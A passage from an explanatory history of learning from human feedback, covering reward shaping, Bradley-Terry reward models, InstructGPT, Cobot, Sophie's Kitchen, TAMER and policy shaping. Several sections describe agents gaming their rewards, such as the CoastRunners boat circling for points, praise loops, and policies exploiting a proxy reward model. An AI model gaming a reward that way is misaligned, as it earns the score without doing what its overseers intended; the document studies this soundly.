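# Preference-based reinforcement learning and human rating practice before 2017, and whether they led to RLHF

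## How machines learn from human judgments, and the historical question

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine on people's opinions of what it does. People compare alternative outputs and pick the better one, a program learns to predict their picks, and further training teaches the machine to produce outputs that the program predicts people will prefer. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with the success of that release. RLHF is now one of several stages in turning a raw language model into a usable product, alongside training on example answers and on problems whose answers a program can check.

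People's judgments shaped how machines behaved long before RLHF. Roboticists let people reward an agent by hand, search companies paid people to grade results, websites learned from clicks, and dialogue researchers tuned their systems on user satisfaction. Yet several of the researchers who brought human feedback to language models gave preventing harm from advanced AI as a reason for their work. Whether the same thing would have happened without them depends on how the older methods worked. Explaining those methods requires a few terms.

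### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Take a robot in a corridor of four squares, with a charging dock on the last one. The square it stands on is the state. It has two actions, left and right, and a left move from the first square leaves it where it is. Every move brings a reward of −1 and the run ends at the dock, so a quick trip costs least. The return is the sum of the rewards over the run. (Many systems also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which this example leaves out.)

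The robot's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action. From the first square, a policy of always going right earns a return of −3. A policy of flipping a fair coin at every square takes twelve moves on average, for an expected return of −12. A trajectory is a record of the states and actions in a run, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory.

For anything much bigger than a corridor the policy is usually a neural network, with a great many adjustable numbers that researchers write together as θ. Policy-gradient methods shift θ in the direction that raises the expected return J:

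∇J(θ) = E[ Σ G_t · ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

Here π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gives to action a_t in state s_t, G_t is the return from that moment on, the sum runs over the steps of a run, and E is an average over many runs. The method lets the agent act, then makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. Practitioners usually subtract a typical return first, so that an action becomes more likely only when the result was better than usual. If the coin-flipping robot reaches the dock in three moves, its return of −3 is better than the usual −12, so those moves become more probable. If it takes thirty moves, they become less probable.

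The formula works the same way wherever the reward comes from, whether that is a game's score, a person pressing a button, or a program that predicts what the person would have pressed.

### Why a reward is hard to write

It is easy to define a numerical reward for reaching a dock, but harder to define one for scrambling an egg, an example used in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear what function that is. A simple approximation may produce behavior that earns the reward without doing what the designer intended.

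OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

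When the final goal is too remote for an agent to reach by chance, designers commonly add rewards for progress along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. DeepMind (2020) used the same boat to show the risk of this practice. The extra rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning each one equals the change in some fixed score of the state. A loop back to the starting point then earns nothing extra. In practice, designers often adjust a reward by trial and error until the behavior looks right to them, so the reward already depends in large part on their informal judgment.

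The difficulty is worse with text. Lambert asks which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. The question of who is president has a right answer that a program could check, but only readers can judge the poems, and they may disagree.

### Four signals a person can give

A rating is a grade for a single piece of behavior, such as a thumbs-up or a score from 1 to 7. It gives the learner some information about how good the behavior was, but the person has to use the scale consistently from one hour to the next, and one person's 5 may be another's 6. Having a person supply every reward is also slow, and Christiano and colleagues judged it "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

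Comparisons require less of people, who only have to pick one of two behaviors. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) recommends them for the many tasks that people find hard to demonstrate or score. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give than scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning. But a single comparison carries very little information. It doesn't show how much better the chosen behavior was, or whether either behavior was good.

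In a demonstration, a person performs the task. The learner can copy the behavior directly or infer a reward that would explain it, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists several problems with learning from demonstrations. Many different rewards fit the same demonstration (a reward that is the same for every behavior fits all of them), the learner struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and people often don't demonstrate the behavior they would want from a machine. Some tasks also rule out demonstrations, since few people can steer a robot with dozens of joints and an inhuman shape.

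The last signal is implicit feedback, which people give without meaning to teach the system anything. Examples are a click, a purchase or the minutes spent on a video. This feedback takes almost no extra effort to collect, and there can be millions of examples. Websites often treat learning from it as a contextual bandit problem, in which the system is given a context, such as the visitor and the hour, picks one option and receives the reward for that option only. A click is evidence that a headline drew someone in, but much weaker evidence that the article was worth reading.

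Designers can combine these signals. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used both demonstrations and comparisons to train agents on nine video games. The agents beat a pure imitation learner on seven of them.

### From comparisons to scores

Reinforcement learning needs a number, and a comparison is only a choice. The usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which also underlies some models for ranking search results. It gives each item a score r and makes the probability of a win depend on the scores:

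P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Suppose A has a score of 1.0 and B a score of 0.0. Then exp(1.0) is about 2.72 and exp(0.0) is 1, so A should win 2.72 / 3.72 of the time, or about 73 percent. With equal scores the probability is 50 percent, and with scores of 2.0 and 0.0 it is about 88 percent. Only the gap matters, so scores of 11.0 and 10.0 also give 73 percent. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

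Nobody observes the scores, so a program has to estimate them from the choices, which it does by minimizing the cross-entropy loss. For each comparison the loss is −log P(the item the person chose), which is smaller the more probability the model gave that choice. If the model gives A a 73 percent probability, the loss is 0.31 when the person picks A and 1.31 when the person picks B.

If people compare A and B ten times and A wins eight, a score gap of 0 gives an average loss of 0.69, and a gap of 1.0 gives 0.51. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.50 at a gap of about 1.39, where the predicted probability that A wins is exactly 80 percent. The fitted scores therefore reproduce the observed frequencies as closely as they can.

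A reward model is a neural network that computes the score from the item itself, such as a segment of robot motion or a paragraph of text. It can therefore score items that no person has seen, which is important because a separate score for each item would cover only those that people had already compared. To compare segments, Christiano and colleagues added up the predicted rewards over each segment's steps and put the totals into the formula. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5 and 95 percent and limits the effect of a careless answer.

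Giving each item a single number simplifies preferences in a way that more data cannot fix. The numbers cannot represent circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or show that two groups of people want opposite things. Lambert describes preference modeling as, at best, squeezing many dimensions into one.

### RLHF for a language model

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in text from the internet. In the vocabulary above, it is a policy, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next word. Predicting web text is a different task from doing what a user asks. The standard account of how to close that gap with human feedback is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022). They turned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT in three steps.

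1. Demonstrations. The team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts. GPT-3 then learned to imitate these answers, using a set of about 13,000 prompts.
2. Reward model. For about 33,000 prompts, raters ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so each one yielded many comparisons at once. A network with 6 billion parameters learned to score answers from these pairs, with the Bradley-Terry formula and the loss described above.
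3. Policy training. The model answered prompts from a further set of about 31,000, with no human labels, and the reward model scored each answer. A policy-gradient algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusted the model to score higher.

The last step has a safeguard. Lambert calls a reward model a proxy objective, and a policy can exploit a proxy just as the boat exploited its targets, by finding text that gets a high score and that no rater would like. So the reward in training is not the score alone but

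r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy in training and π₀ the model from the demonstration step. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from π₀, and β sets how heavy it is.

Raters preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85 percent of the time. They also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the full-sized GPT-3. Training on demonstrations alone produced part of the improvement. Plain GPT-3 did worst, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt did better, training on demonstrations did better still, and training on comparisons did best.

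Ouyang and colleagues said these preferences were mostly those of their own raters and researchers. The raters agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

### Four claims in one question

The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues presented learned rewards partly as a response to worries that AI systems might pursue goals at odds with human values, and InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's Alignment team. Safety-motivated researchers, whose stated reason for the work is to prevent harm from advanced AI with the wrong goals, therefore have a visible part in the history of RLHF. These facts don't settle how different that history would have been without them.

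"Would RLHF have happened anyway?" runs together four claims:

1. Someone would have trained agents on learned human preferences.
2. Someone would have applied this to language models.
3. It would have become standard in products.
4. All this would have happened by a certain date.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Papers from before 2017 are direct evidence on whether anyone else would have trained agents on learned preferences. They are weaker evidence on language models, where the answer depends on who was close to combining the two and what they still lacked. Adoption in products also depends on the alternatives, since companies might have stopped at demonstrations if those were cheaper and nearly good enough. These claims mean little without a date, because "it would have happened eventually" could describe a delay of one year or fifteen.

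Kaufmann and colleagues find the term RLHF only in work from 2021 onwards, as another name for what researchers had been calling preference-based reinforcement learning, so a search for "RLHF" misses most of the earlier work. Several of the dates below come from their account, and the order of the work on language models comes from *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023).

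- 1996: Richard Maclin and Jude Shavlik publish a reinforcement learner that takes advice from a human observer.
- 2000: Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell publish algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning.
- 2001: Charles Isbell and colleagues train an agent on rewards that people give it directly.
- 2009: Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduce TAMER, which learns from a trainer's approval and disapproval.
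- 2010: Lihong Li and colleagues use a contextual bandit, with clicks as the reward, to choose news stories for Yahoo's front page.
- 2011: Two groups, one led by Riad Akrour and one by Weiwei Cheng, independently introduce preference-based reinforcement learning.
- 2017: Christiano and colleagues train deep neural networks on comparisons of short video clips.
- 2019: Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tune language models on human choices among four continuations.
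- 2020: Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, do the same for summaries, with pairwise comparisons.
- 2021: OpenAI's WebGPT applies human feedback to a model that searches the web to answer questions.
- 2022: OpenAI publishes the InstructGPT paper in March and releases ChatGPT in November.

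## Rewarding an agent by hand: from advice to TAMER

People gave learning agents instructions before they gave them rewards. Reinforcement learning usually needs many practice runs, and in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) tried to reduce that number by letting a person watch the learner and occasionally make suggestions.

Their learner used Q-learning, which estimates, for each state s and action a, the total reward Q(s, a) that will follow if the agent takes a and then acts as well as it can. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. On the third square of the four-square corridor, one move from the dock, the correct value is −1 for going right and −3 for going left, because going left takes one move and reaching the dock from there takes two more. Maclin and Shavlik computed these estimates with a neural network.

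The person wrote advice in a small programming language. Nandivada's lecture slides *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)* (2000) reproduce an example for a simple video game: if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north, move east and then north. The system turned this rule into extra units inside the network, where later training could strengthen good advice and remove the effect of bad advice. Agents without advice averaged a total reward of 1.32 after 3,000 practice games. Agents that received one of four pieces of advice after 1,000 games, and then practiced for 2,000 more, averaged between 1.72 and 2.01. These figures come from an early version of the system. Maclin and Shavlik's *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* found that advice helped no matter when it arrived during training.

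Advice carries a lot of information, but the adviser has to write code and know what the agent should have done. Approving or disapproving takes less expertise, because people can often tell that an agent did badly without knowing why, as Knox and Stone (2009) point out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*.

In clicker training, animal trainers pair the sound of a clicker with a treat until the click works as a reward by itself, and then click when the animal does something right. In 2002 Frédéric Kaplan's group tried this on a robot dog, and Bruce Blumberg's group tried it on a simulated dog that could learn sequences of actions and link them to spoken cues. Neither group measured performance against an explicit standard, so Knox and Stone thought it unclear whether the methods would work for anything more complex than tricks.

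### Cobot and its fading feedback

Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-only online world where people moved between rooms, chatted and typed commands to act out gestures. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, raise a topic in one of four ways, start one of two versions of a word game called a roll call, comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues wanted the agent to learn which of these actions people enjoyed.

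Anyone in the same LambdaMOO room as Cobot could train it by typing "reward" or "punish". Users were already hugging and spanking Cobot before it could learn, so the team counted those gestures as weaker rewards and punishments (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000, *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*). The team also expected a few enthusiasts to supply much of the training. To stop those people from dominating, they had Cobot learn a separate policy for each user and act on a mixture of the policies of whoever was in the room.

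Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every twenty actions. Most users gave little feedback, with 218 giving it 20 times or fewer. One person, "User M", gave it 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total. For most users, Cobot learned almost nothing and kept choosing actions nearly at random. For User M, it learned to choose roll calls 99 percent of the time, which matched what User M had rewarded.

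By the usual standard of reinforcement learning, though, the experiment looked like a failure, because the average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues attributed the decline to users getting bored with actions they had once liked and to satisfied users no longer giving feedback. Even User M gave less feedback as Cobot's behavior came to match User M's tastes. A missing reward could therefore mean that the user was bored, absent or satisfied.

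### Sophie's Kitchen

Cobot's designers treated a person's reward like any other reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) tested whether people use rewards that way. It used a video game, Sophie's Kitchen, in which a simulated robot named Sophie learns to bake a cake by Q-learning. Sophie has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The task has roughly 10,000 states, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt.

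Eighteen people trained Sophie for as long as they thought necessary. They were paid between $5 and $10, depending on how well Sophie could bake alone afterwards. They could not give orders, only rewards between −1 and 1, which they sent by dragging the mouse. They could also click on an object to direct a reward at it. The learning algorithm ignored the choice of object, which the researchers recorded only to find out what people meant.

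The instructions described these messages as feedback, but many participants used them to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, which makes no sense as feedback because Sophie had not yet done anything useful with it. Eight participants gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had last used.

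Q-learning has no way to interpret a reward for the future. It credits each reward to the action just completed, using the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions available there, α is the size of the learning step and γ is the discount factor. Sophie's α was 0.3. Suppose Sophie has just turned to face the shelf, all the estimates are 0, and a participant sends +1 to mean "now pick up the bowl". The estimate for turning rises to 0.3, while the estimate for picking up the bowl doesn't move.

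All but one of the participants still taught Sophie the task. On average 69.8 percent of their rewards were positive, and most people gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was mostly doing the wrong thing. Some said they thought encouragement would work better. Thomaz and colleagues also suspected that people gave up on punishment because it had no visible effect.

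Thomaz and Breazeal knew the Cobot results and expected people to give Sophie less feedback over time. Instead, feedback became more frequent over the first three quarters of training, as people noticed that it was working. The settings may explain the difference. Sophie's trainers were in a laboratory for one session with money at stake, whereas Cobot's users had come to LambdaMOO to talk to one another, and the Cobot experiment ran for months.

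### How praise creates loops

Too much praise can mislead an agent that adds up its rewards. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known example. The researchers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles near the starting point, because part of every circle headed towards the goal.

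The corridor robot can have the same problem. Each move earns −1. If a trainer adds 3 for every move to the right, the direct three-move trip to the dock earns 3 × 2 = 6. But a step right followed by a step left earns (−1 + 3) + (−1) = 1, and the robot can repeat that forever, so with no discounting the best policy is never to dock.

This is reward shaping gone wrong. (Psychologists use "shaping" for something slightly different, which is rewarding an animal for closer and closer approximations to the desired behavior.) The safe, potential-based kind of bonus comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and a move from s to s′ earns the bonus

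F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the four squares of the corridor have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and γ = 1, a move right still adds 3 to the reward, but a move left now subtracts 3. Stepping right and back gives a total reward of −2, the same as without the bonus. Every route from the first square to the dock collects the same net bonus of 9, so the shortest route is still the best.

The general proof takes one step of algebra, which Klassen (2016) sets out in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The values of the best policy in the original task satisfy the Bellman equation:

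Q\*(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right. The result is

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + F + γ max ( Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the task with the bonus, so the value of each action in that task is Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). The bonus lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so their order stays the same. (Without discounting, the end state needs separate treatment.) Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of additive bonus can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

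Good potentials also speed up learning. If Φ(s) equaled the true value of each state, the agent would barely need to look ahead, so Klassen suggests using an estimate of that value as the potential, such as one based on the distance left to the goal. But according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robot learning has used plain bonuses without the guarantee.

An engineer can inspect a bonus formula and fix it, but a person pressing a button would find the rule harder to follow, because they would have to take back the reward they gave for progress every time the agent undid that progress. Of the rewards Sophie's trainers gave, 70 percent were positive, which suggests that people don't do this naturally. An agent that tries to maximize approval over time may then find a way to keep earning praise without finishing the job.

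### How TAMER works

Peter Stone, who had also worked on Cobot, and Bradley Knox avoided the problem by not adding up approval. *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) removed the task's own reward and trained the agent on a person's signals alone (Knox and Stone, 2008).

The method assumes that the trainer has some function H(s, a), which says how much they approve of action a in state s. The agent learns an approximation, Ĥ(s, a). In the first experiments this was a weighted sum

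Ĥ(s, a) = w · f(s, a)

where f is a list of numbers describing the state and the action, and w is a list of weights that start at 0. The agent then repeats a short loop:

1. Read the trainer's signal h since the last step. It is positive for approval, negative for disapproval and 0 for silence.
2. If h is not 0, compute the error h − Ĥ for the earlier action and change the weights by α × error × f.
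3. If h is 0, leave the weights alone.
4. Observe the new state and compute Ĥ for every available action.
5. Take the action with the highest Ĥ, store its features, and wait for the next step.

The third line deals with the ambiguity Cobot encountered. A silent trainer might be looking away, or might have left because the agent was already good enough. If the program treated silence as a score of 0, it would gradually unlearn whatever the trainer had praised before leaving.

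In the video game Tetris, where the player stacks falling pieces and clears full rows, the features described how a placement would change the board. For example, two of them, the number of new holes and the rise in the tallest column, might have weights of −0.4 and −0.1. If the agent places a piece that makes one hole and raises the tallest column by two rows, the predicted approval is −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6. The trainer presses the negative key, so h is −1 and the error is −1 − (−0.6) = −0.4. With α at 0.1, the weight for holes changes by 0.1 × (−0.4) × 1 = −0.04 and the weight for height by 0.1 × (−0.4) × 2 = −0.08. The new weights are −0.44 and −0.18, which lower the predicted approval for the same placement to −0.80.

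That one key press can change the next decision. Suppose the agent must choose between making one hole with no rise and making no hole with a rise of three rows. Under the old weights, these options score −0.40 and −0.30, so the agent would have chosen the rise. Under the new weights, they score −0.44 and −0.54, so it chooses the hole.

The agent always takes the action it scores highest and never experiments at random. Knox and Stone found that it usually still explored enough, because a trainer who keeps punishing a bad action eventually pushes its score below that of some alternative, which the agent then tries. The scores don't need to be accurate, as long as they rank the actions as the trainer would.

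People also take time to react. In Tetris the agent placed less than one piece per second, which left time to judge each placement. In faster tasks a signal may concern something that happened several steps ago. TAMER therefore uses a probability distribution over human delays to give each recent step a credit equal to the probability that the signal was about that step. One experiment assumed delays spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds and used steps of about 0.15 seconds. If the signal arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. The agent multiplies each step's features by its credit, adds the results and makes the usual update with the total.

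### Why only immediate approval counts

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the discounted return, because a single reward from the environment may not reflect whether the last move was good. In chess, a sacrifice looks bad until it wins the game twenty moves later, and the learner has to work out which earlier moves led to the win.

A human trainer can do much of this work in advance. Someone who understands the game approves of the sacrifice when it happens, so Knox and Stone treated the trainer's signal as a label on the recent action that already accounts for the action's long-term effects. On that assumption, adding up future approval would count those effects twice. The agent only has to choose the action with the highest Ĥ, and learning H becomes an ordinary prediction problem. Because the agent never adds up future praise, it also has no incentive to repeat a loop of actions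 to collect more of it.

The assumption limits the agent to its trainer's foresight. Knox and Stone acknowledged that the method might need changes for tasks where results come late or part of the behavior is hidden. They also assumed that a signal refers to something the agent has just done, an assumption Sophie's trainers often violated. Later methods, including policy shaping and COACH, interpret the same signals differently.

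TAMER already had one of the two main parts of RLHF, a reward model in the modern sense. This model, Ĥ, predicted the trainer's feedback, and the agent could keep using it after the trainer stopped giving any. But the agent chose its actions directly from those predictions. TAMER had no second stage in which reinforcement learning trained a separate policy to score well on them.

### Tetris and Mountain Car

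Nine people trained Tetris agents, five with a background in artificial intelligence and four with none in computer science. After two practice runs each, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that had learned without a trainer:

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games to reach peak |
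|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method with RL | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER was far ahead of the autonomous programs after three games, but it was far behind after several thousand, and the best of them eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Knox and Stone suspected that the learning rule was part of the cause, since other programs that made small updates of a constant size had also done badly at Tetris. It was also possible that 22 features were enough to describe an excellent Tetris policy but too few to describe a person's approval.

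The second task was Mountain Car, in which a car sits between two steep hills and is too weak to drive straight up to its goal, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. For this task, Knox and Stone ran their own autonomous agents for comparison, using Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm known to do well on Mountain Car. They tuned one agent for its results after 3 attempts and another for its results after 20.

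Nineteen people trained TAMER agents for 20 attempts at a time. On average, their agents beat the first version of Sarsa throughout and the second for about five attempts, after which the second caught up. Over all 20 attempts, the TAMER agents spent less total time reaching the goal than either version of Sarsa. But the trainer mattered a good deal. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both versions, while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 attempts. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

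These experiments are good evidence that ordinary people can teach an agent quickly by pressing two keys. They are weaker evidence that the method captures what people want, because the researchers told the trainers how the task was scored and asked them to train for a high score. Both tasks already had a reward that a program could compute, which is also why autonomous learners could overtake the human-trained agents. Knox and Stone next planned to combine human feedback with the task's own reward, relying on the person early in training and on the task's reward for fine-tuning.

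## What a trainer's approval means: policy shaping, COACH and Deep TAMER

Knox and Stone built TAMER on the assumption that a key press expresses approval of a recent action. But trainers can mean other things by the same press. Suppose a person is teaching a simulated dog to cross a garden without trampling the flowers. The dog tramples them twice. On the third attempt it goes around them, by a needlessly long route, and the person praises it. A designer could interpret that praise in at least three ways:

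- A reward: the praise is worth +1, and the dog should collect as much praise as it can over time.
- A label: going around was the right action at that spot.
- A comment on improvement: going around was better than what the dog usually does. Once the dog knows the short route, the same detour might earn a scolding.

An algorithm built for one of these meanings can fail badly when the trainer has another in mind.

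### Going in circles for praise

Cobot and Sophie both treated praise as an ordinary reward and added it up over time. Knox and Stone noticed in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) that researchers who did this also discounted future rewards unusually heavily. Cobot used a discount factor γ of 0.7, which makes a reward two steps away worth only 49% as much as an immediate one. Sophie used 0.75, and TAMER in effect uses 0. Designers rarely go below 0.9 when a program supplies the reward.

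Knox and Stone suspected that far-sighted agents would fail because people praise too much. In their earlier experiments with Tetris and Mountain Car, 45 of 46 trainers gave more praise than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers praised more than they punished even though their agents could not clear ten lines a game.

Such praise could trap a far-sighted agent in a loop like the corridor robot's. A loop that earns an average of 0.5 per move is worth 0.5 / (1 − γ) if repeated forever, which is 50 when γ = 0.99 and infinite when γ = 1, whereas reaching the goal ends the praise. Knox and Stone called this the problem of "positive circuits".

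To test the idea, they took the reward models that 19 Mountain Car trainers had produced with TAMER and used each one as the reward for a reinforcement learning agent. With γ = 1, the car never reached the goal within the 400-step limit under any of the 19 models. With γ = 0.99, it failed under 18 of them. Every model also predicted more total praise for the agent with γ = 1 than for the agent with γ = 0, even though the agent with γ = 1 did worse at the task.

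Those trainers had been rewarding a short-sighted agent, though, and might have pressed the keys differently for a far-sighted one. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 people train agents online in a maze of 30 squares, with discount factors ranging from 0 to 1. Agents with higher discount factors did worse. Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit, including half of the models from people who had punished more than they praised. One participant, whose agent had a discount factor of 0.9, reported that only the punishment key seemed to work.

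A short-sighted agent with γ = 0 learns which move to make on each square but not where the goal is, so the trainer has to micromanage it and start training again if something blocks the usual route. Knox and Stone (2015), in *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, found a partial remedy. They changed the maze so that reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start without ending the run, so finishing no longer cut off future praise. Agents with any discount factor below 1 then generally did well. But these agents recomputed the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per move, which is impractical in a large task. When Knox and Stone tried agents that mostly updated nearby squares, excess praise caused problems again.

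These experiments already combined a reward model with reinforcement learning, as RLHF does. But the trainers judged single moves by pressing keys, and the tasks were toy problems.

### Praise as a label

In 2013 *Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues at Georgia Tech, proposed treating feedback as a label instead. It used each "right" or "wrong" from a trainer as evidence about which action is best. The group included Charles Isbell, who had worked on Cobot, and Andrea Thomaz, who had worked on Sophie's Kitchen.

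Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that each label is correct with probability C. For one action in one state, let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is best is then

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

This follows from Bayes' rule. If the action is best, the chance of seeing r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones is proportional to C^r (1 − C)^w. If it isn't, the chance is proportional to (1 − C)^r C^w. If the prior odds are even, the odds that the action is best are the ratio of the two, (C / (1 − C))^(r − w), where r − w is Δ.

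With C = 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 0.80, two give 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94, and three give 0.98. Five "right" labels and three "wrong" ones also give 0.94, because only the difference between the number of "right" and "wrong" labels matters. If the trainer is barely reliable, with C = 0.55, two "right" labels give 0.60.

The agent also learns from the game's score, which gives it a second estimate of how likely each action is to be best. Advise multiplies the two estimates. Suppose a frog at the roadside can jump or wait, and the trainer has twice called jumping right, so the labels give jumping 0.94 and waiting 0.06. The agent's own experience gives jumping 0.3 and waiting 0.7. The products are 0.28 and 0.04, and rescaling them to sum to 1 makes jumping 87 percent likely to be best. If further experience raises the agent's own estimate for waiting to 0.99, the combined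 estimate for jumping falls to 14 percent, so enough experience can outweigh a trainer's mistake.

Advise never adds up labels along a route, so an agent can't accumulate praise by going in circles. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that counting labels to get Δ in effect turns them into values. The reviewer is right about the arithmetic, but Δ affects only the choice among actions in a single state.

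Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They measured total reward over 300 games, on a scale where 0 is the score of an agent without a trainer and 1 is the maximum possible. When the trainer labeled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while treating the labels as rewards scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the trainer labeled half of the actions and got 80 percent of the labels right, Advise still scored higher in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05) but lower in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17). Treating sparse or unreliable labels as rewards also sometimes made Pac-Man move back and forth between two squares until the ghost came close.

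The trainer in these tests was a program that knew the best action and made errors at random. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) called for further experiments with people. These would be useful because the formula treats every label as independent, but a person who misunderstands the game will give the same wrong label each time, and each repetition will increase the confidence Advise assigns to it. The survey also describes an experiment by Krening and Feigh in which telling an agent what to do took less training time than critiquing it, led to better performance and gave users a better experience. That fits the behavior of Sophie's trainers, who had tried to use rewards as instructions.

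### Learning from silence

Like TAMER, Advise ignores the trainer's silence. Robert Loftin and colleagues tried to learn from silence with an algorithm called SABL, which, like Advise, treats praise and punishment as evidence about the policy the trainer wants. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes SABL as adding adjustable parameters for how often the trainer gives explicit praise or punishment.

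Those habits determine what silence means. A trainer who praises 80 percent of correct actions but punishes only 20 percent of mistakes is silent after 20 percent of correct actions and 80 percent of mistakes. If an action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, this trainer's silence leaves a 20 percent chance that it was right. With a trainer who has the opposite habits, the chance is 80 percent. An agent can estimate the habits from cases that other feedback has already settled. If a trainer often says nothing after actions that are clearly correct, later silences are weaker evidence of a mistake.

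Cederborg and colleagues studied the same question for policy shaping in 2015, according to *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018). Cobot's problem remains, though, because a trainer who has left the room is silent whatever the agent does.

### COACH and feedback on improvement

TAMER, Advise and SABL all assume that a trainer's response to an action doesn't depend on how the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. Participants responded to each step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels including a mild electric shock at the negative end and treats at the positive end.

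The dog was not really learning. On the third walk every participant saw the same mediocre detour, but the first two walks differed from group to group:

| Dog's first two walks | Mean response to the first step of the third walk | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Straight through the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| The same detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| The best route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if they had seen the dog do worse, and to punish it otherwise. Other researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as an agent improves. Fatigue could explain that decline, but not why one group tended to praise the same step that another tended to punish.

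MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people's feedback resembles the advantage function:

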